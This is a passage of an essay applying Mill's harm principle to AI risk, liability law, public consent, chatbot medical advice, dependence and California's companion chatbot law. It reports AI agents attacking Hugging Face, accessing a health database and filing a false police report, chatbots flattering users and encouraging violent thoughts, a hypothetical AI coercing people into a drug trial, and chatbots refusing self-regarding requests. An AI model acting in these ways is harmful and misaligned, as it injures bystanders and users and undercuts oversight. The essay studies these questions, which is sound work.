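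A developer who thinks the true chance is zero, or too small to justify any precaution, disagrees with the critics about facts. Mill's essay cannot settle that disagreement. It shows only that the developer's disbelief does not turn a risk to other people into a risk to himself.

### The developer who would die too

If AI killed everyone, it would kill the people who built it. This seems to make the developer more like the walker, and it gives the company the obvious defence that nobody would build something he expected to kill him and his children.

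The defence has some force, because people who share a danger usually take more care than people who don't. A developer who moved to a bunker before switching on a new model would alarm us more than one who stayed at his desk. But the bus driver would be on the bridge too, and a developer might accept a considerable chance of death for fame, wealth or the excitement of seeing what happens.

His incentives are also badly skewed. In the worst case, he would lose his own life and about eight billion other people would lose theirs. If all went well, he might become one of the richest people alive. Even a fairly prudent person could accept that gamble, though it would be terrible for the people who had no share in the winnings.

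Competition weakens the defence further. A developer who believes a rival will build the dangerous system anyway may think he will die whether or not he stops. Fear of death then gives him little reason to stop, and he may as well try to win. In their complaint, the nonprofits object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The companies may sincerely believe they are in a race, and they may even be right, but if so, we cannot rely on their instinct for self-preservation to protect the rest of us.

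Besides, most of the harms that worry legislators would not kill the developer. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Nobody at OpenAI was in danger when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a cyberattack on a hospital in another state probably wouldn't kill an executive in San Francisco.

A restriction that prevented human extinction would also save the developer's life, possibly against his wishes. That does not make it paternalistic if the reason for it is everyone else's safety. An onlooker who stops the bus also saves the driver, but the onlooker would have the same right to stop it if the driver had already jumped clear. The case for the restriction does not depend on whether the developer's own life may count in its favour, as Grill thought the stunt performer's should, because one life adds very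 little to the other eight billion.

### What the argument from harm to others has to prove

The argument that does fit frontier AI has nothing to do with what the developer knows or wants:

1. Society may restrict conduct that creates a serious risk of harm to people who have not agreed to it, if the restriction does more good than harm.
2. Developing or releasing certain frontier models creates a serious risk of this kind.
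3. The people in danger have not agreed to it.
4. A particular restriction would reduce the risk by enough to justify its costs.
5. Therefore, society may impose that restriction.

Mill supplies the first premise. The third looks easy to establish, though it is hard to say what would count as agreement by a whole population. The second and fourth need separate evidence for each restriction.

The July attack is some evidence for the second premise, as are the other incidents in the nonprofits' complaint, such as AI agents gaining access to an Australian government health database and submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents suggest that developers cannot always control their models and that outsiders may suffer as a result. They do not show that a model could kill thousands of people, and a prosecutor who proved every incident would still have to explain how such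 failures could grow into a catastrophe.

But a risk can harm people before the worst happens. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. According to Swenson, the nonprofits make a similar claim for themselves and say they have had to divert resources from other work. Similarly, a bus company that sent its drivers over a rotten bridge would burden the bargemen below if they had to post a lookout every day.

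A total halt is hardest to defend on the fourth premise. An order against five companies would not bind a developer in another country. If customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival, the order might leave everyone in more danger. Claims Journal reports that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China. This fear can be an excuse for doing nothing, but anyone proposing a restriction still has to say what the restricted companies' competitors would do.

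A halt would also affect people outside the companies who have done nothing wrong. Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, says AI could bring scientific breakthroughs and help guard against cyberattacks. If he is right, a long halt would harm some third parties to protect others. Mill's rule provides no way to weigh a patient who misses a treatment against a person who avoids a disaster.

Under the eight states' condition, OpenAI could resume developing self-improving models once it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. If "ensure" means guarantee, the condition may be almost as strict as a ban, since nobody knows how to guarantee alignment. Otherwise, it seems milder than a halt. Florida's request for outside oversight would be easier to satisfy, so it would be easier to justify on weaker evidence.

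Someone other than the developer may cause the harm. A terrorist may use a company's model to build a weapon, or a careless rival may learn from its published work. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of Mill's principle. The narrower reading allows society to interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful. The broader reading also allows it to interfere with harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm to others. The narrower reading is enough to justify restricting a company whose own agents attack strangers. Restricting a careful company because someone else might misuse its discoveries may require the broader one.

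Mark Tunick, whose work the paper discusses, has recently defended the narrower reading, arguing that only this reading explains Mill's opposition to legal interference with prostitutes. Mill told the Royal Commission that he wanted the law to act on the husbands and not on the women, which at least shows that he cared whom it restrained. A similar preference today would favour acting first on whoever creates the danger, who will sometimes be a developer and sometimes the person misusing its model.

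### Weil and Ball on harm to bystanders

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, centres his case for suing AI companies on harm to third parties. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that developers create risks, including catastrophic ones, whose costs fall on other people. Economists call such a cost a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Tort law is one way to do that, because it lets people sue those who have harmed them.

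Weil separates bystanders from customers much as Mill separates people who have consented from people who have not. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he says that customers who dislike an AI product can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which puts some pressure on the company to improve it. Bystanders can't switch because they aren't buying the product. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil is therefore less interested in changing how companies treat the users of AI doctors or self-driving cars than in what happens to people outside the transaction.

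Weil thinks ordinary negligence law would not protect bystanders well enough. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It does not ask whether the trip was worth the danger, or whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system at all. He prefers strict liability, which would make the developer pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful.

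One advantage of this approach is that it does not require everyone to agree about the risk beforehand. A developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated can go ahead, expecting to pay little, and if he is wrong he has to compensate his victims. This is a good answer to his doubts as long as the victims survive and he has enough money to pay them.

For a catastrophe, neither may be true. Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a trial of a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would give each victim another $20 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk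 it took while courts could still enforce the payment.

Weil's method is ingenious, but someone has to estimate the 0.2 percent. He admits that this would be difficult, but answers that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, before anything has gone wrong. He also concedes that his method would work poorly if small failures did not come before large ones. A company that expected its first serious failure to be catastrophic would have little reason to fear a jury's verdict.

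Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks people like Weil pay far too much attention to bystanders. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he proposes that AI companies and their commercial customers should mostly divide the risks between themselves by contract. AI systems might negotiate the terms, offering a florist more generous protection than a hospital, and companies that took part would be safe from most lawsuits. Replying to a reader below the essay, Ball complained that AI safety advocates dwell on third-party harm because it suits concerns they already had, and neglect nearly everything else. He suspected that harms to people with no connection to the product would be fairly rare, and wanted to talk about the more mundane risks that businesses and their insurers face every day.

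Ball is probably right that most disputes about AI will be between companies and their customers, and a good policy would address them. Bystanders still matter, however few disputes involve them, because they have not agreed to the risk. A customer can read a contract and refuse it, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the risk of an attack by OpenAI's experimental agents. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties, which would be welcome, but two people cannot decide between themselves how much danger a third must accept. Events since the summer of 2026 have also weakened his guess that such harms would be rare.

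Ball concedes that his system of contracts probably would not cover catastrophes by itself, and suggests adding technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. He also doubts that the threat of lawsuits does much to prevent very large disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. If he is right, this counts against Weil's remedy but strengthens the case for protecting third parties in some other way.

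Others have drawn that conclusion, or want tougher liability. An article summarised by The ALI Adviser supports expanding negligence law for AI, but finds problems with tort liability that changes in legal doctrine couldn't adequately fix. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* favours the rules that American courts apply to activities like blasting. Several US senators from both parties want to impose criminal as well as civil liability on the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. All of these proposals are compatible with Mill's principle, which allows society to protect third parties but doesn't specify whether judges, inspectors or prosecutors should do it.

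Making companies pay and stopping them may also overlap. Weil would have the law require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model. Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the law required cover for all the damage from such an incident, Weil's rule would keep a model that could cause one off the market as effectively as a ban.

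## Whether humanity can count as a single walker

The comparison between the developer and Mill's walker fails mainly because the developer endangers other people. A defender of the bridge example can try to avoid this problem by treating humanity as the walker. People often say that "we" are building AI and that "we" may destroy ourselves. On this view there are no third parties, because the one who takes the risk is also the one who would fall.

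Both sides can use this version. A critic of AI companies can say that humanity doesn't understand the danger, so someone should hold it back, while a defender can say that humanity has heard the warnings and is free to cross. Both arguments work only if humanity is an agent that makes choices, building frontier AI is one of those choices, and the choice binds people who object.

If all this were true, the defender would gain more than the critic. Mill lets a competent adult run an uncertain risk once somebody has warned him, and many people have heard this warning. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports a US poll from September 2026 in which 73% of adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If humanity were one well-informed walker, holding it back for long would be hard paternalism. A critic who says that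 humanity is endangering only itself gives up his best argument, that some people are endangering others.

### An agent with nobody to stop it

Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, says that if groups are agents over and above their members, then others can probably treat them paternalistically. He leaves open whether any groups are. Some look like agents. A company's board can decide to build a bridge, sign the contract and later change its mind, and we say that the company did these things even if two directors voted against them.

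Humanity has no equivalent of a company's board to make decisions on its behalf. The United Nations General Assembly gives every government one vote, regardless of how many people it governs or how it came to power. The Assembly has never voted on whether to train the next frontier model, a decision that a handful of companies make for themselves.

The analogy also lacks an onlooker. In Mill's example, he is a second person standing safely on the bank. Nobody stands outside humanity, so anyone who "stops humanity" is stopping some people for the sake of others and needs the harm principle to justify it.

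Mill warned against this use of "we" in the first chapter of *On Liberty*. Some liberals had thought that a nation that chose its own rulers would need no protection from them, because it would not tyrannise over itself. Mill replied that the people who exercise power are not always the people they exercise it over. Self-government, he wrote, is "not the government of each by himself, but of each by all the rest", and the will of the people means in practice the will of the most numerous or the most active part of them. The same applies to the claim that "we" have chosen to build frontier AI, because the most active part of humanity in this case is a few thousand employees and their investors.

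Even if everyone participated, humanity would not be a single walker. Grill imagines three people, each of whom wants to punch one of his companions and is about to be punched by the other. Somebody separates them, so each can neither throw a punch nor receive one. Grill argues that this is not paternalism, because each person benefits from someone else being held back rather than from being held back himself.

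Suppose every adult on Earth were training a dangerous model at home. A general ban would protect each of them slightly from their own model and far more from billions of other people's models. It would be almost entirely a measure against harm to others, even though everyone was doing the same thing.

Grill thinks the case is different when two supporters of rival sports clubs agree to fight and take pride in risking injury for their teams. The danger is part of what each wants, so stopping the fight is paternalistic. But hardly anyone is drawn to frontier AI by the chance that it might kill them.

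### Whether a majority can agree for everyone

Mill allows people to take risks together. In his fifth chapter he says that any number of them may settle by mutual agreement "such things as regard them jointly, and regard no persons but themselves". For example, if one of six climbers on a rope slips, he may pull down the rest, but they have all agreed to take that risk, and nobody else is in danger.

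Mill comes closest to a collective walker when he discusses mutual agreements, which depend on everyone's consent. He says they raise no difficulty as long as the will of everyone involved stays the same. He also thinks that people should generally have some freedom to back out of their agreements, except perhaps those about money. A climber roped to others has this freedom because he can untie himself at the next ledge, but nobody can withdraw from a catastrophe after it has happened.

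Eight billion people will never agree unanimously about anything, so we need to ask whether less than unanimous agreement could be enough. Public health officials have a similar problem, because a town cannot put fluoride only in the water of residents who want it. In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent* (2009), Grill asks when we may treat a divided group as if it had consented. He is writing about rules that restrict people's options, not about dangers that others impose on them, but much of his argument carries over. He calls group consent "only metaphorical" and says we should not confuse it with a democratic vote. A legitimate parliament may be justified in passing a law even though the people who opposed it have not agreed to it.

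Grill compares two imaginary armies to show that majority support is not enough for a group to count as consenting. In Sparta, a proposed decree would stop warriors from spending their afternoons in a shady courtyard. 81% of the warriors would welcome the decree, although it would hardly affect them. The other 19% can bear the training only because they spend those afternoons complaining to each other. In Athens, a proposed decree would build a courtyard. There, 81% of the warriors desperately want somewhere to talk, while the other 19% dislike the idea but would lose only a shorter walk to the fields. Grill thinks we can treat only the Athenians as having consented, because their minority has so little to lose.

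People who refuse the risks of frontier AI are more like the Spartan minority, since they could lose their lives. A supporter of AI can reply that the majority may have lives at stake too, if AI would cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. This reply is serious, but Grill points out that adding up everyone's gains and losses in this way is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which consent matters only indirectly. A project might pass that test and be justified, but it would be misleading to say that the people who refused had consented.

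Grill also worries about people who consent for someone else's good. Suppose one group rarely chooses an unhealthy option and supports banning it for the sake of another group, which often chooses it and opposes the ban. Grill thinks the size of the first group makes no difference, because its members cannot consent for the second. Likewise, people who favour AI because they believe it will benefit those who object to it cannot consent for the objectors, even if they are right about the benefits.

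Majority consent therefore cannot make a shared risk self-regarding, because Mill's test requires everyone in danger to agree. A large majority may help to justify imposing a risk on the rest, but that is still a decision about harm to others. Grill suggests that it may be more sensible to justify public health policies without appealing to group consent, and this seems even more sensible when a policy might kill people who voted against it.

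### Children, future people and foreigners

About two billion people are under fifteen. Mill's principle of liberty covers only adults, so he can hardly count children as consenting to a catastrophic risk. Parents accept risks for them all the time, for instance by driving them to school, but such risks are small and taken mostly for the child's benefit.

Mill denied that parents could treat their children's lives as their own. He complained that people behaved as if a man's children were "literally, and not metaphorically, a part of himself", and resented any legal interference between father and child. Someone who says that humanity is risking only itself makes the same mistake about every child in the world.

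Nobody can ask future people for their consent. Mill mentions that a marriage may have "called third parties into existence", and both parents then have obligations to them, whatever the couple agree between themselves. Similarly, the survivors of an AI catastrophe could not settle matters only among themselves, because their grandchildren would have to live with the damage. But future people's lack of consent can't rule out every risky decision. A ban on frontier AI would also shape their lives without their consent, and if it delayed an important cure, some of them might wish we had taken the risk.

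People in other countries can speak for themselves, but they have no vote in the United States, where most frontier developers work. The country has about 4% of the world's population. If its government accepted a chance of human extinction, it would accept that risk for the other 96% too.

We shouldn't assume that the other 96% would refuse. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 of the countries, most adults who knew about AI expected it to improve their daily lives. But these are opinions about AI in general, and someone can be glad to have a chatbot translate their letters without agreeing to let a company in California risk their life.

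### Paying people in advance

If developers cannot get everyone's consent, perhaps they could pay for the risk instead. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, explores this idea in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. Ordinary liability insurance pays victims after an accident. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so the policy would be useless and an insurer could sell it very cheaply. Soares therefore says developers should pay everyone they endanger in advance.

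He thinks of this as a trade. Airlines expose people on the ground to a very slight danger, and in principle could pay each person a very small sum for it. The price would rise with the danger, so a reckless company would find its project too expensive.

Trout (2024) proposes a scheme that looks similar. Developers of large models would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its risk, and the government would cover disasters. The fee would encourage caution, but it would not go to the people in danger. Trout concedes that governments could not pay after an existential disaster either.

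One reader of Soares's essay tried to put a price on the risk of AI causing an apocalypse. Superforecasters, people with good records at prediction, had estimated a 0.38% chance of this happening before 2100. Valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output, the reader arrived at about $100 billion a year until 2100, or roughly $12 a year for each of eight billion people. The figure is this low only because the calculation leaves out the value of human life, as the reader admits. In effect, it values each person at about $250,000.

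Another reader would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million. If everyone asked for that much, developers would owe $8 quadrillion, dozens of times what the world produces in a year. He would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Since the developers would be endangering everyone at once, a single rich person could make the whole project impossible by refusing.

That last objection shows why payment cannot stand in for consent here. Suppose the owner of an unsafe bridge offers a bargeman $500 to pass underneath during a test of the planks. If the bargeman is free to refuse and wait until the test is over, he agrees to the risk by taking the money. But nobody can refuse the risk of extinction just for himself. Either everyone gets a veto, and somebody is sure to use it, or people are paid whether they agree or not. Payment without agreement is compensation, like the money a government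 gives a landowner when it forces him to sell a field for a railway. The government may be justified, but the landowner has not agreed, and unlike the victims of extinction, he survives to spend the money.

Soares would also let companies make some of the payments out of what their AI eventually earns, but nobody would be alive to collect those payments if the AI killed everyone. A reader calls this option a big loophole because OpenAI could promise humanity 91% of the universe instead of 90% and carry on as before.

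Soares replied that the scheme was underspecified and that he was not recommending it as a policy; he wants governments to enforce a shutdown. He was arguing that even people who distrust government should object when someone risks other people's lives without being able to pay for it, which he considers an indirect form of theft. That argument holds despite the difficulties about price, but it doesn't support treating humanity as a single walker, because a price requires a buyer and a seller, and a single walker would be both.

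### What the polls can show

Polls are the nearest thing to asking everyone. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

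The main result doesn't seem to depend on forcing people to choose. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Even so, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace" and only 2% said "too slowly".

Roser compares five US surveys of 1,320 to 3,488 adults, conducted from March to October 2026. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be very inaccurate. The results vary with the wording of the question. In June, Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm.

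None of these surveys asked people whether they consented to anything. Someone may think AI is developing too quickly and still want it. Someone else may be happy with the pace because he has never heard that AI could kill him.

Quinnipiac's September question about survival comes closer: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser is probably right to conclude that most Americans believe there is a risk. But someone who is "somewhat concerned" might put the chance at one in three or one in a million, and the question leaves out what they would gain by accepting that risk.

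To ask for consent, a pollster would have to state the size of the danger and the benefits on offer, and somebody would have to be bound by a "no". Even then, a well-chosen sample of two thousand adults, which can show fairly accurately what a country thinks, could not agree to a risk on behalf of everyone else.

Polls are much better at showing that consent is missing than that it exists. If a bus driver says all his passengers have agreed to cross, one refusal proves him wrong. A company that claimed the public had accepted its risks would struggle to explain why most adults in its own country want AI to develop more slowly, or at least think it is going too fast.

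In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Requiring public support would stop a few companies from imposing a danger that most people reject, though people who still objected would not have consented. The scientific condition matters too, because Mill's test requires consent to be "undeceived", and people might support a project after hearing only about its benefits.

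### Risks that governments accept for everyone

A defender of AI companies can fairly object that no society asks for everybody's consent. Governments build nuclear power stations and go to war even when some citizens bitterly object. Mill himself says that society may compel a person to bear "his fair share in the common defence", which might get him killed.

Some people wouldn't consent to a ban either. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows by its title alone that opinion is mixed. A patient whose treatment arrives five years late because of a ban hasn't agreed to the delay. If a policy were wrong whenever some of the people it affected hadn't consented, both building frontier AI and banning it would be wrong.

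The objection is right that consent cannot settle the matter. Someone has to decide for other people, and an elected government has a better claim to do so than a company, because it answers to voters and is not supposed to profit from the decision. But this is a reason for governments, rather than developers, to decide how much risk is acceptable. A government that merely declines to regulate has not shown that it weighed the risk and found it worth taking.

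Voters do not seem to have given anyone clear authority to make that decision. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. People also vote on taxes, immigration and much else, so a candidate's victory does not necessarily mean that voters support their position on AI.

Elections also work mainly by letting people correct mistakes. Mill writes that democrats of his time hoped for a government that the nation could promptly remove. If a government approves a badly designed power station and it leaks, voters can remove the ministers and have the station closed. No election could follow a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a government that wanted to accept such a risk would have to justify it to the public beforehand.

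## AI risks that users take for themselves

An adult who asks a chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until Monday resembles the man crossing Mill's bridge much more than an AI developer does, because he is the one who may die if the answer is wrong. A woman who comes to depend on an AI companion and a man whose delusions a chatbot encourages also bear the risk themselves, though their families may suffer too. A parent who asks about a baby's fever is risking someone else's life. But when an adult asks on his own behalf, Mill's conditions apply almost as Mill wrote them.

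Somebody had already established that Mill's bridge was unsafe. Researchers have begun to do the same for chatbots, with mixed success.

### Medical advice

Many people already take this kind of risk. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

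The best experiment so far, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested people as well as chatbots. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned most participants to consult one of three chatbots and let the rest use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

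On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than a control group without chatbots. The chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

Part of the problem was that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 out of 30 sampled conversations. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

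This was a large randomised trial, but the participants only imagined being ill, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's medical knowledge may not reach the person using it, but weaker evidence that chatbots lead people into danger, since the control group was about as bad at choosing what to do.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 written cases with varying details to test ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to hospital. Those 64 responses covered only four written cases, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack. The service made no such errors in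 a further test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original cases to six other models. On the same four emergencies, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter from A to D, as in the original test. When they could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%, but every one of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour option. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would tell a dying person to stay home. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

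### Dependence and delusions

The strongest evidence on emotional dependence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its tendency to befriend users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

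People who talked to the friendlier versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. Yet they found those versions less engaging over the weeks. The friendliness had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. For friendly versions that also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. Because the versions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that a company's design choices affect how attached people become. But a pattern in people's ratings is not a diagnosis of addiction, and the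 study lasted only four weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI. The heavier users ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

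The evidence on delusions is much weaker, although the harm can be much worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Another AI model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They found signs of delusion in 15.5% of the users' messages and signs of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

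These logs show what can go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. It is also unclear from the logs whether the chatbots caused the delusions or made existing ones worse. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases by the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that runs a community for people harmed by AI. These cases involve a lot of suffering, but the people counted are a tiny fraction of those who use chatbots.

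### Warning adults and protecting people in crisis

For most adults, all these risks are "only a danger", so Mill's rule is to warn them. There is nearly always time to warn them, because a company can show a warning before the user types anything. Even a man who asks for information during an asthma attack needs only a short answer telling him to call an ambulance.

The warning should be specific enough to help him decide. A warning that the chatbot may miss an emergency, and that leaving out a symptom can change its advice, would be more useful than one that says "AI can make mistakes", because doctors also make mistakes.

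Once an adult understands a risk, he should be free to take it. Suppose a widow has read about the trial by Kirk and colleagues and still wants to spend her evenings talking to an AI companion. She may enjoy the conversation without expecting it to improve her health, and nobody else can tell her what that enjoyment is worth. If she became so dependent that she could no longer weigh the matter, a soft paternalist might step in. But wanting something more while liking it less, as many people do with their phones, is much milder than that kind of dependence.

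Mill allows force, and not only a warning, when someone is a child or cannot think properly. For a chatbot company, force can mean ending a conversation, withholding an answer or closing an account.

A minor and an adult in a psychotic or suicidal crisis may both need this protection, but for different reasons. The law will treat a fifteen-year-old as a minor for years, however sensible he is, and a company that knows his age can restrict him without reading his messages. An adult in crisis normally has a right to decide for himself, and he regains it when the crisis passes, so any restriction should be short. The company usually learns of the crisis only from what he writes, so it has to monitor his conversations and will sometimes mistake fiction for a real crisis.

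A warning is least likely to work on someone in a psychotic crisis. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, so a man who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret universe to him may treat the warning as part of a conspiracy. Interrupting the conversation and involving another person seems more promising.

Suicidal thoughts are different, because someone may have them and still understand everything he reads. Mill would not let others restrain him merely for being unhappy. But a company can't examine him, and death is irreversible, so the company can reasonably treat him as in crisis until someone better placed to judge has spoken to him.

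Sometimes the user also endangers other people. One of the 19 people Moore and colleagues studied came to believe that OpenAI's employees had to be killed, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Once a user threatens others, the harm principle allows interference even if he is thinking clearly.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes some of these protections compulsory for companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. General assistants like ChatGPT probably fall under the definition when they can sustain a relationship, and most people who turn to AI for company use general assistants.

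The law's main duties fit Mill's distinctions fairly well.

| What the operator must do | For whom | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Everyone | Warning |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Everyone | Warning |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Everyone | Warning |
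| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Everyone | Prohibition |
| Disclose that the user is talking to AI, even if this is obvious | Known minors | Warning |
| Remind the user to take a break at least every three hours | Known minors | Brief interruption |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of explicit conduct | Known minors | Prohibition |

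From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, without identifying anyone. These reports are a little like Mill's register of poison sales with the buyers' names removed. Users who suffer an injury because an operator breaks the law may sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Adults mostly get warnings, as Mill would want. The exception is the rule on suicide content, which protects people in crisis but may also restrict people who are not. If an operator applies it clumsily, the chatbot may refuse to talk to a bereaved father about how his son died.

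The interruptions are very mild. A teenager can read the reminder and carry on talking, and the law does not expressly require an operator to end a conversation even with someone in crisis. A hotline referral helps only if it appears at the right moment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner in only four of 14 suicidal cases. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner always appeared when he described only his symptoms but never when he added normal test results. *Large language models for late-life depression*, another 2026 study, found that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases and Gemini in eight.

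The law firm ZwillGen notes that the extra protection for minors applies only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which gives a careless operator a reason not to find out.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. One, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have reminded all users every three hours that the chatbot was not human. Another, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would also have limited unpredictable rewards and other ways of keeping people talking. Adults lost little when legislators dropped the reminders, since the participants in Kirk's trial knew they were talking to AI and grew attached to it anyway. Losing the limits on rewards may have mattered more. Such limits would be impure paternalism if users knew that an operator was using these rewards on them and wanted it to, but few are likely to know.

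### When a chatbot refuses

Companies also restrict users when no law requires it. A developer may, for example, make its chatbot refuse to discuss drug doses, extreme diets or explosives. Kevin Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that companies should impose such restrictions for only two reasons: to prevent accidental misuse of a technology, and to stop people, by proportionate means, from violating other people's rights. He accepts, as a drawback of liberty, that some people will then use technology in ways the rest of us dislike.

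A private company can limit people's liberty by declining to help them if they have nowhere else to go. A shopkeeper who won't sell cigarettes doesn't do this, because his customers can buy them next door. But in a talk reported in The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023), Kevin Mills pointed out that very few companies can afford to build AI systems, so everyone else has to use them on those companies' terms. If one chatbot refuses to explain how to fast for a week, the user loses a few minutes. If they all refuse and he has no other good source, he loses the option, even though no law forbids him to fast. *On Liberty* is about the pressure of society as well as the power of the state, so Mill could hardly ignore that loss.

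How much justification a refusal needs depends on whom it protects. When someone asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the chatbot may refuse in order to protect the people he might infect, even if he is willing to infect himself. Someone who wants to fast risks only his own health. The chatbot can help prevent an accident by asking whether he takes insulin and telling him what might go wrong. If it still refuses after he has shown that he understands, it is protecting him from his own choice, and neither of Mill's two reasons justifies that.

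They do not obviously cover a suicidal user either. If he asks what dose would be lethal, he is not misusing the chatbot by accident, and he may threaten nobody else's rights. Mill's exception for people who cannot reflect is a better reason to refuse him.

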